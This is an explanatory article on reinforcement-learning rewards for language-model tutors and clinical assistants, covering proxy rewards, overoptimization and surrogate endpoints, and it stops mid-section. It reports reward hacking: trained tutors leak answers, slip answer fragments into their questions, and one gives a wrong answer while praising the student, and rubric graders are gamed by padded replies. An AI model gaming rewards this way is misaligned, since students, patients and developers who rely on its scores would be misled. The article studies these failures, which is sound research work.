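# Reinforcement learning for language-model tutors and clinical decision support: the risks of imperfect rewards

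## How reinforcement learning trains tutors and clinical assistants

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring method turns the result into a number, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have used it at scale since 2022 on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They used it first to fit responses to people's preferences and later to improve the models' mathematics and programming. Researchers now also apply it to models that tutor students or answer medical questions.

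A student solving 3(x − 4) = 18 writes 3x − 4 = 18 as the next line. A language-model tutor could give the correct answer, x = 10. It could expand the brackets and leave the rest to the student. Or it could ask what the 3 in front of the brackets multiplies. A teacher might well prefer the question, because the lesson is meant to help the student expand brackets alone, in a different equation, next month.

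A 58-year-old woman might tell a health assistant that her chest has felt tight since the morning, worse on the stairs, and ask which antacid works fastest. The assistant should tell her to get emergency care. The outcomes that matter are whether she goes and how she is a week later.

The outcome developers want, such as lasting learning or better health, is the *target*. A student's test result next month or a patient's health next week could be used to score a conversation, but neither is available when the conversation ends, and a training run needs scores for tens of thousands of responses. Developers therefore replace the target with a score they can measure immediately, called the *proxy reward*.

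### Policy, reward and episode

A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do next in each situation. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as the policy, the prompt plus the text produced so far as the situation, and the next token (a word or a piece of a word) as the action. The reward is a single number, usually given only at the end of the response, with zero for every earlier step. An *episode* runs from the first token of the response to the last.

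A tutor's question can't be judged until the student has answered it. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, therefore treated the whole dialogue as one episode. Their tutor, a 7-billion-parameter model, discussed a maths problem for up to 16 turns with a *simulated user*, here a second language model playing the student. The tutor received one score at the end for everything it had written. The update gave every tutor turn equal credit, so a good hint and a clumsy one in the same dialogue were reinforced or discouraged equally.

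Reinforcement learning usually comes after other training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce, token by token, example responses that people have written or selected, without needing a score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the other, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their standard forms, both methods learn from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own latest attempts, so it can find high-scoring behaviour that nobody put in the examples.

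### Four sources of reward

Yang and colleagues sort rewards by whether the supervision comes from labelled comparisons, fixed rules, or a language model acting as judge. Training on whole conversations adds another source, the result that a simulated user reaches.

When the reward comes from human preferences, annotators read two responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that scores each response, to predict those picks. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, this formula gives about a 73 per cent chance that people prefer A. This method works for qualities that a reader can judge immediately, such as tone and clarity, but an annotator comparing two tutoring replies does not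 see how the student is doing a month later.

The reward can come from *a checkable answer*. A program compares the final answer with a key, or runs generated code against tests. Many mathematics and programming problems can be checked this way, as can medical exam questions and cases with a known diagnosis. The method doesn't fit either exchange above well, because the student is meant to find the value of x and there is no answer key for the woman's message.

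A reward can be computed with a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria. A language model, called the grader, decides which criteria a response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was roughly the share of the available weight that the response earned. For the woman with the tight chest, one criterion might be that the reply tells her to call an ambulance, and another that it does not offer an antacid as the solution.

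A reward can come from a simulated user's result. After each dialogue, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had the simulated student attempt the problem several times. The reward was the share of correct answers, minus a penalty if language-model judges objected to the teaching. This design combines three of the four reward sources: a simulated student, checkable answers, and judges that apply written criteria to the conversation.

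### From scores to training: GRPO

Both of those experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The standard method before it, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It draws several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the yardstick. Each response receives an *advantage*:

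advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the tutor produces four replies to the student's bracket error, and each reply's reward is the share of a simulated student's next five attempts that are correct. The rewards in this example are invented.

| Reply | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that x = 10 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.21 |
| Expands the brackets for the student | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.73 |
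| Asks what the 3 multiplies | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.73 |
| Praises the effort and says to try again | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.21 |

The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is about 0.41 using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. (Dividing by one less than the group size would shrink the advantages to about 1.05 and 0.63.) The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the first two rows and lowers it for those in the last two, while a clipping rule limits the effect of any one step. The tutor becomes more likely to give the answer and less likely to ask the question, even though the algorithm has worked correctly.

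Because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, only relative scores within the group matter. Rewards of 0.60, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.50 yield the same four advantages. If four medical answers are nearly equal in quality and the grader scores long ones slightly higher, that difference determines the direction of the update. The model learns nothing from four identical scores. Larger groups make the average steadier. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used eight dialogues per problem.

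Many training runs add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its response probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. (Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.) Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that he revised in September 2026, calls this penalty the most popular safeguard in training on human preferences. It is less common in GRPO, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set its weight to zero. The penalty contains no information about students or patients, so it limits both helpful and harmful changes to the model.

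### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward by behaviour that does not serve the target, or harms it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy allows this. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy and a target form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

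J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_target(π) > J_target(π′).

This means that some change of behaviour raises the proxy reward but lowers the target reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the target reward. Suppose the proxy rewards only a clean attic. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1, while the target reward falls from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, it still omits the kitchen, but no switch raises the proxy reward while lowering the target reward.

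Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the target reward. They proved that, across all policies that choose actions by probability, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the target does or if one of the two rewards rates every policy equally. Almost every proxy anyone would use is therefore hackable. The definition is deliberately strict, since a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful switch exists, even though training may never find it. It is also narrower than the everyday meaning in one respect, because the target reward must fall. A medical assistant that pads its answers to please a grader, without making them worse for the patient, is hacking its reward in the everyday sense but not under this definition.

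*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is easier for developers to test. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the target under some base policy, but optimizing the proxy makes the target lower than it was under that policy. For a clinical assistant, developers could test whether patients fare worse with the trained model than with the model from which training started.

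The general idea is older than machine learning. Lambert quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here, the target is the proxy reward. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, illustrates the law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners paid by the number of nails, the factory made tiny, useless ones, and when they then paid by weight, it made lumps of steel.

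### The overoptimization curve

A hackable proxy can still be useful for a while. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long it stays useful. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

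The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, it followed d(α − βd). This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Adding a KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training sooner, though the researchers thought this could depend on their settings.

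DPO also follows the overoptimization curve, even though it doesn't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues could not determine the role of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the gain a policy can achieve grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. The smaller term sets the limit, so once K reaches log M, further optimization brings no gain and risks doing harm. More data raises that point, but slowly. Under this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the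 maximum gain by only about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak reward depends on M, using up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, against 80.3 per cent for the square root of M. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, so it is less certain which formula is right than that peak reward grows slowly with M. A larger limitation for this report is that a model supplied all the preferences, and the researchers picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

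At least one curve for medicine comes from actual training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy against a cheap, weak grader and tested it throughout on HealthBench, an external benchmark of medical answers. The benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising. With a stronger grader, the benchmark score kept improving until the end of the run. The decline therefore depends on the grader's quality as well as the length of training.

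Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. Lambert distinguishes the two by noting that an overoptimized policy does improve on the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong target. A developer who tests on new patient questions with the same grader and the same kind of rubric may therefore not notice the problem.

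### Where error enters

A proxy reward can diverge from its target at four points, and fixing the problem at one does not fix it at the others.

A reward can be imperfect because of what it measures. If a tutor is rewarded when the student solves an equation today, the reward doesn't measure whether the student can still solve it next month, even if the scoring is flawless. Similarly, if the writer of a medical rubric forgets to require that the reply ask about breathlessness, a better grader using that rubric still won't check for it.

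The grader can also misjudge whether a reply meets a sensible criterion. It may credit a reply with telling the woman to seek emergency care when the reply only mentions that chest pain can be serious. Mahmoud and colleagues isolate this error by having three stronger models mark the same responses against the same rubric, so any difference between their marks and the grader's must come from the marking. They then look for faults in the rubric itself by comparing the stronger models' verdicts with those of strong judges that have no rubric.

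Even when each part of a reply is marked correctly, the worse reply can get the higher total. If emergency referral is worth 10 points and six pieces of sound general advice are worth 3 points each, a reply with all the advice and no referral gets 18, while a reply that only sends the woman to hospital gets 10. Yang and colleagues observe that developers with several aims usually add up the scores using fixed weights, so someone has to decide in advance how much each aim counts. In the tutoring experiment, a single number set how much the judges' disapproval counted relative to the student's success, and at zero only success counted.

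Simulated users introduce errors of their own, because even a reward that is well chosen, marked and weighted can be based on someone unlike the real user. The student in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment was a language model with 8 billion parameters, and they picked problems that it could already solve in 1 to 60 per cent of its attempts. The model still had the whole dialogue in its input when it took the test after the lesson, whereas a real student tested a month later would have to rely on memory.

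## Measures that stand in for learning and health

Psychologists distinguish *learning* from *performance*. Soderstrom and Bjork's *Learning Versus Performance* (2015), a review of several decades of experiments, defines learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that supports *retention* and *transfer*. Retention is the ability to recall something after a delay, such as a month, and transfer is the ability to use it on a new problem or in a new setting. Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice or straight after it. A student who solves five bracket equations in a row has performed well, but the teacher needs a later test to find out whether the student has learned to expand brackets.

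Conditions that raise performance during practice can reduce learning. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Problems Improves Learning*, taught college students to calculate the volumes of four unfamiliar solids. Some students practised one kind of solid at a time, while others worked through the problems in mixed order. During practice, the one-at-a-time group got 89 per cent right and the mixed group 60 per cent. On a test a week later, the one-at-a-time group scored 20 per cent and the mixed group 63 per cent. The test required students to work out which formula to use, which the one-at-a-time group had never had to do. If a tutor's reward were the share of practice problems answered correctly, training would favour the schedule that led to lower test scores.

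Learning can also happen without any visible change in performance. In maze experiments that Soderstrom and Bjork discuss, rats that found no food at the end of the maze wandered for days with little sign of improvement. Once the researchers put food there, these rats soon ran the maze about as well as rats that had found food all along. Practice scores, whether low or high, are therefore weak evidence of whether anything is being learned.

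### Practice and exam scores with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment that measured both practice and unaided performance among nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions each. In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem in its method, which makes the exam a *near-transfer test*.

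Only the practice period differed between classes. The control classes had textbooks and notes. Other classes had GPT Base, a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 with a prompt to help the student solve the problem. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt containing the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and not the answer.

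The scores below run from 0 to 1. For each of the two GPT groups, the score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool.

| Group | Practice, with any help provided | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. If the practice score is the proxy reward and the exam score is the target reward, the two rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because switching from the control condition to GPT Base raises the proxy and lowers the target. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its safeguards prevented the drop in exam scores, which were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's.

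Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mainly used GPT Base as a crutch. The problem was therefore *answer leakage*, in which a tutor hands over the solution that the student was meant to work out. GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4, also gave many wrong answers. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 problems, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But its logical errors on a practice problem did not measurably increase the harm on the matching exam problem.

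Students who used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Asking students how much they had learned would not have shown that the practice scores overstated their learning.

No one trained either tool by reinforcement learning for this experiment, so the results show that a tempting proxy is faulty, but not that a model trained on it would exploit it. The exam separates performance with help from performance without it, but because it came at the end of the same session, it doesn't measure what the students remembered a month later.

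### Tests a week later

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County Schools practised maths on a computer platform. The researchers randomly varied whether students had AI support and whether they worked under a mastery rule built around getting three answers right in a row. All the students were due to take a test one week later.

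The mastery rule led more students to reach three correct answers in a row, but on its own it did not improve scores on the delayed test. Many teachers would accept three in a row as a sign of understanding, and a developer could easily use it as a reward. AI support helped students get the next attempt right after a mistake. The most encouraging delayed results came from combining AI with the mastery rule, although Oreopoulos and colleagues describe these gains as marginally significant and concentrated on one of the practised exercises. Oreopoulos told FutureEd, in *From the Field*, that there were "at least some hints" of positive value compared with no AI.

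A smaller experiment gave a more favourable result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the laboratory groups could use ordinary AI tools. Students in those groups scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on an unaided test, or 0.27 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary among students.) A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

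The difference from the Turkish result may come from what students asked for. In the undergraduate experiment, students most often used AI to have concepts explained. Those who used it this way kept their test gains, while those who had it write for them produced better essays in the first session but lost that advantage without it. This comparison is weaker than the main result, because students chose how to use the tool and may have differed in other ways. Even so, scoring only the essays written with AI would have misled a developer, because average essay quality barely changed in the first session, but the AI group wrote clearer and more relevant essays a week later without help.

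Access to a tutor is an even poorer stand-in for learning. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools who had Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Although 96 per cent of students tried it, the median student messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Maths achievement rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, similar to the gain from Khan Academy practice without AI.

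Few studies of language-model tutors include a delayed test. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) classified 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Seventy-six offered at least evidence about the quality of the teaching, such as ratings of a tutor's hints. Ten measured learning in real students, and only one of those met the survey's strict standard for transfer or delayed retention. Developers therefore have very little data for checking which immediate scores predict lasting learning. The count doesn't show that the tutors in the other studies failed, because many of the 88 studies never set out to measure learning.

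### Earlier reinforcement learning in teaching

Researchers have tried since the 1960s to optimize the order of teaching activities with reinforcement learning and related methods. *Where's the Reward?* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2019) reviewed the experiments that compared the learned policies with other ways of ordering a lesson. The learned policies did significantly better in more than half of the studies.

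Policies did well at scheduling practice of paired items, such as foreign words and their translations, where psychologists already had good models of memory and forgetting. Results were more mixed when a policy had to choose between types of activity, such as showing a worked example or setting a problem. Doroudi and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had worked best when researchers constrained it with theories of how people learn. They also recommended testing a policy against several models of the student before using it, because a policy can look excellent under the model that produced it and still fail with real students.

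*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined this older approach with a chatbot. The researchers ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools and analysed results for 770 students. Every student had the same chatbot, which was prompted to hold back answers until the student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned students to either a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard, or a sequence chosen by an algorithm.

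The algorithm kept a set of estimates of each student's starting level, learning speed and highest attainable performance. After each problem, it updated these estimates using a language model's count of the student's serious attempts and rating of the student's chat with the tutor. It then simulated many possible sequences of difficulty levels, picked the one with the best predicted performance, and assigned a problem at the first level in that sequence.

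On a written exam without digital devices, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (standard error 0.067), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. The gain was 0.215 for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. The same conversion puts the low end of the confidence interval at about one month.

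This is good evidence that a reward built from immediate signals can lead to better results on a separate exam. But the trial did not test a language model trained by reinforcement learning to tutor. The learned policy chose only among four difficulty levels, and both groups used the same prompted chatbot. A policy that chooses the next problem from a bank checked by teaching assistants has few ways to raise its score without teaching, while a language model that writes every reply has many more, including stating the answer.

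### Patient outcomes and surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades under a different name. A *patient outcome* is how a patient feels, functions or survives. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that a trial uses in place of a patient outcome, usually because it changes sooner. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, for example, and tumour size for survival.

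A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a condition that can be written as

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Once researchers know the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment a patient received should not help them predict the outcome any better. Roughly, this means the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Blood pressure would fail this condition as a surrogate for survival if the drug that lowered it also damaged the liver.

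The best-known failure of such a measure comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart-attack survivors who had frequent extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart were more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. CAST tested whether the drugs saved lives. Patients first took the drugs to see whether their extra beats decreased. If they did, the researchers randomly assigned the patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

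*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months. Of 755 patients taking a drug, 63 (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5 per cent) taking the placebo. Most of the difference came from deaths due to abnormal heart rhythms, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent.

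Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but it was wrong to assume that suppressing them would reduce deaths. The researchers could discover this only by comparing deaths between randomized groups, not by counting heartbeats more carefully.

CAST shows that a treatment can improve a clinical proxy and still harm patients, even when the proxy has a plausible mechanism and a real correlation with the outcome. This doesn't discredit all surrogates, since trials have shown that several kinds of blood-pressure drug also prevent strokes. CAST also involved no learning algorithm. Doctors and drug companies chose the treatments, so we can't use the trial to estimate how often reinforcement learning would find a harmful way to improve a surrogate.

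### Cost as a stand-in for need

A proxy is sometimes wrong for one group of patients before anyone optimizes a treatment against it. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, because sick people usually cost more and insurers already hold the data.

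At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The software did not use race as an input. The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care.

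The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an audit that compared its predictions with actual bills would have found little wrong. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a different measure of health. They then trained another version to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 26.7 per cent of the highest-scoring group with this version, compared with 14.1 per cent with a version trained on cost.

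The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was trained by supervised learning on past records, not by reinforcement learning, so they did not observe reward hacking. They showed that a model can do harm by accurately predicting the wrong quantity. If developers rewarded a clinical assistant for lowering costs, the reward would contain the same gap in spending from the first training step.

### Rewards in clinical reinforcement learning

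Reinforcement learning for hospital treatment has used both patient outcomes and surrogate measures as rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies, 16 of them about drug doses. In one, Weng and colleagues trained a policy to set blood-glucose targets for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

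Weng and colleagues could reward 90-day survival because they trained on old hospital records, which already showed whether each patient had lived that long. But the records only show what happened under the treatment that doctors gave. Weng and colleagues estimated that their policy would cut deaths from 31 per cent to 24.7 per cent, but they based that figure on simulated patient histories, not on treated patients. A chatbot's newly written reply to a patient has no recorded outcome to reward.

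Other researchers chose rewards that arrive sooner. Prasad and colleagues trained a policy to decide when to take patients off a ventilator. It lost reward for every extra hour of ventilation and gained some if vital signs stayed steady after the machine was removed. The penalty reflects a real aim because long ventilation is associated with higher mortality, but stopping too early is also associated with higher mortality. *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* (Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated cancer trial in which Yauney and colleagues used smaller tumours to approximate patient outcomes. Researchers in this field often subtract a penalty for side effects, which makes the reward more complete but requires them to decide how much toxicity to accept for a smaller tumour.

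### Common proxies

The delay in the table is roughly how long a developer would have to wait to observe the target itself. The last column gives one way a policy could raise the proxy without improving the target, whether or not anyone has seen it happen in training.

| Proxy | Target | Delay | A way to raise the proxy without serving the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems solved with a tutor's help | Solving similar problems alone | Weeks or months | Give the student the answer |
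| Three correct answers in a row | Retention | A week or more | Set nearly identical problems one after another |
| A simulated student's score after the lesson | A real student's learning | Weeks or months | State the solution where the simulated student can copy it |
| A grader's rating of the teaching | Retention and transfer | Weeks or months | Ask guiding questions even when the student needs an explanation |
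| Time spent with the tutor | Regular, useful practice | A school term | Prolong conversations |
| Rubric coverage, the share of a checklist's weighted points that a medical reply earns | The patient gets the right care | Hours to weeks | Add correct but minor advice |
| A patient's rating of a reply | Better health | Days to months | Reassure a patient who needs urgent care |
| Fewer extra heartbeats | Survival after a heart attack | Months | Prescribe a drug that suppresses the beats but can cause fatal rhythms |
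| Accurate prediction of medical costs | Extra care for those who need it most | A year or more | Rank patients with high bills above sicker patients who get less care |
| Fewer hours on a ventilator | Recovery | Days to months | Stop ventilation too early |
| Smaller tumours | Longer life in better health | Months or years | Raise the dose until side effects outweigh the benefit |

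## Tutors that give away the answer

The students who used GPT Base got answers because they asked for them, and nobody had trained that tool to tutor. Reinforcement learning can make a tutor give away answers much more often, even when its instructions forbid it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model, never to reveal the answer. It leaked the solution in 29.3 per cent of test dialogues before training, and in 89.5 per cent after training that rewarded only the student's success.

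### From a simulated lesson to a reward

Each episode began with a maths problem that had a single numerical answer. The simulated student opened with an attempt at a solution about half the time, and the tutor opened otherwise. The tutor could see the problem but not the answer key, so it had to work out the solution itself.

After the dialogue, the student wrote eight complete solutions. The share with the correct final answer is the *solve rate*, r_sol.

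A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then graded the teaching by reading the whole conversation under two sets of instructions. One told it to reject the dialogue if the tutor gave the full answer at the outset or solved the key steps without involving the student. The other told it to check that the tutor wrote short, natural messages and let the student do most of the talking. The grader gave two verdicts under each set, and the teaching score r_ped was 1 if all four were favourable and otherwise 0.

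The reward combines the two scores:

reward = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ

The penalty λ (lambda) is a number that the developers choose before training. When the grader accepts a dialogue, the second term is zero and the reward is simply the solve rate. When the grader rejects it, the reward is the solve rate minus λ. (The researchers also used small bonuses and penalties for formatting and length, which the examples below ignore.)

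### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the problem is 3(x − 4) = 18. In this example, with invented numbers, a tutor that states the solution gets a solve rate of 0.95, but the grader rejects the dialogue. Guiding the student instead lowers the solve rate to 0.50, but the grader accepts the dialogue.

| λ | Reward for telling | Reward for guiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
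| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | −0.55 | 0.50 |

Guiding earns more only when 0.50 is greater than 0.95 − λ, which means that λ must exceed 0.45.

GRPO makes the switch from telling to guiding abrupt. If four of the eight dialogues on this problem give away the answer and four guide the student, then with λ at 0.40, each telling dialogue gets an advantage of +1 and each guiding dialogue gets −1. With λ at 0.50, the signs reverse. The size of the advantage stays at 1, however small the difference in reward between the two kinds of dialogue.

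The threshold is the difference between the two solve rates, so it varies by problem. If guiding yields a solve rate of 0.80 on an easier problem, any λ above 0.15 is enough, but if it yields 0.10 on a hard one, λ has to exceed 0.85. A tutor trained with λ at 0.5 could therefore get the most reward by guiding on easy problems and giving the answer on hard ones, where a student most needs to be taught. When λ is above 1, every accepted dialogue gets a higher reward than every rejected one, regardless of their solve rates.

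### Results at different penalties

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems. Gemma3-27B, a model from a different family, judged leakage, so that a tutor could not do well just by fitting the grader used in training. The last column shows a teaching score (higher is better) from another model that was not used in the reward.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues that leaked the solution (%) | Separate teaching score |
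|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3 | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

With λ at 0, training more than tripled the rise in the solve rate but lowered the separate teaching score. This is reward hacking if we accept that score as a rough measure of good teaching. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also saw tutors with low penalties put parts of the answer into their questions, such as asking what 2 + 3 makes when that sum is the last step.

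With λ at 1.5, the tutor gave away the answer in only 5.4 per cent of dialogues, and the solve rate rose by 21.2 points, compared with 36.2 for the other tutor. The student took the test on the same problem with the whole dialogue in view, so much of the 36.2-point rise could be copying, and the 15-point gap may not reflect lost learning. The experiment can't show which tutor would leave a student better able to solve another equation.

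Leakage did not fall steadily as λ rose. It was higher at 1.0 than at 0.75, and the tutor trained at 1.25 did better than the one trained at 1.0 on every measure in the table. The formula doesn't explain this, since raising λ above 1 no longer changes the order of accepted and rejected dialogues. Chance is a plausible explanation, because the researchers report only one result for each setting and warn that simulated dialogues add variance and can make training unstable. The two graders may also have disagreed about what counts as a leak. A developer therefore can't predict the leakage rate from the formula and has to train and test at each value of λ, which is affordable at this scale because each run cost about $400.

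A low leakage rate doesn't guarantee sound teaching either. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a dialogue from the λ = 0.75 tutor as a good example. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key instead of the x² key and gets 9. The number entered was 81, so the right key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor leaked a wrong answer by telling the student that the correct result would have been 81, then asked for the answer and praised the student for working it out alone. Neither set of grading instructions included a check of whether the tutor's mathematics was correct.

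### A test with the tutor's words hidden

In October 2026, two of the same researchers and a new colleague proposed changing the test instead of adjusting the penalty. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) argue that the original reward and penalty conflict, because telling students the answer is the easiest way to raise the solve rate. The title comes from a 2007 paper by Koedinger and Aleven on how much help to give, a problem every tutor faces because too little help leaves the student stuck and too much means the tutor does the work.

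Their training method, EDUARDO, tests the simulated student on a problem it hasn't discussed with the tutor. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite thousands of maths problems with new numbers or a new story, so that the same solution method still worked. In one pair, the tutor discusses the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 (53), and the test asks for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034 (50). Knowing the first answer doesn't help with the second. This is a near-transfer test, like the exam in the Turkish experiment.

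Macina and colleagues also replace each of the tutor's messages with the word "hidden" during the test, so the student sees only its own messages. They call this a *masked near-transfer test*. If the tutor expanded 3(x − 4) and the student just replied "OK", the student has nothing from the dialogue to help it solve 5(x − 2) = 20. A student that wrote that the 3 multiplies both terms can still read that explanation.

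The score is the student's improvement over its success rate on the new problem without any tutoring. Write p_pre for that earlier rate and p_post for the rate after the dialogue, each measured over 16 attempts. Then

gain = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre) if the student improved,

gain = p_post − p_pre if it did not.

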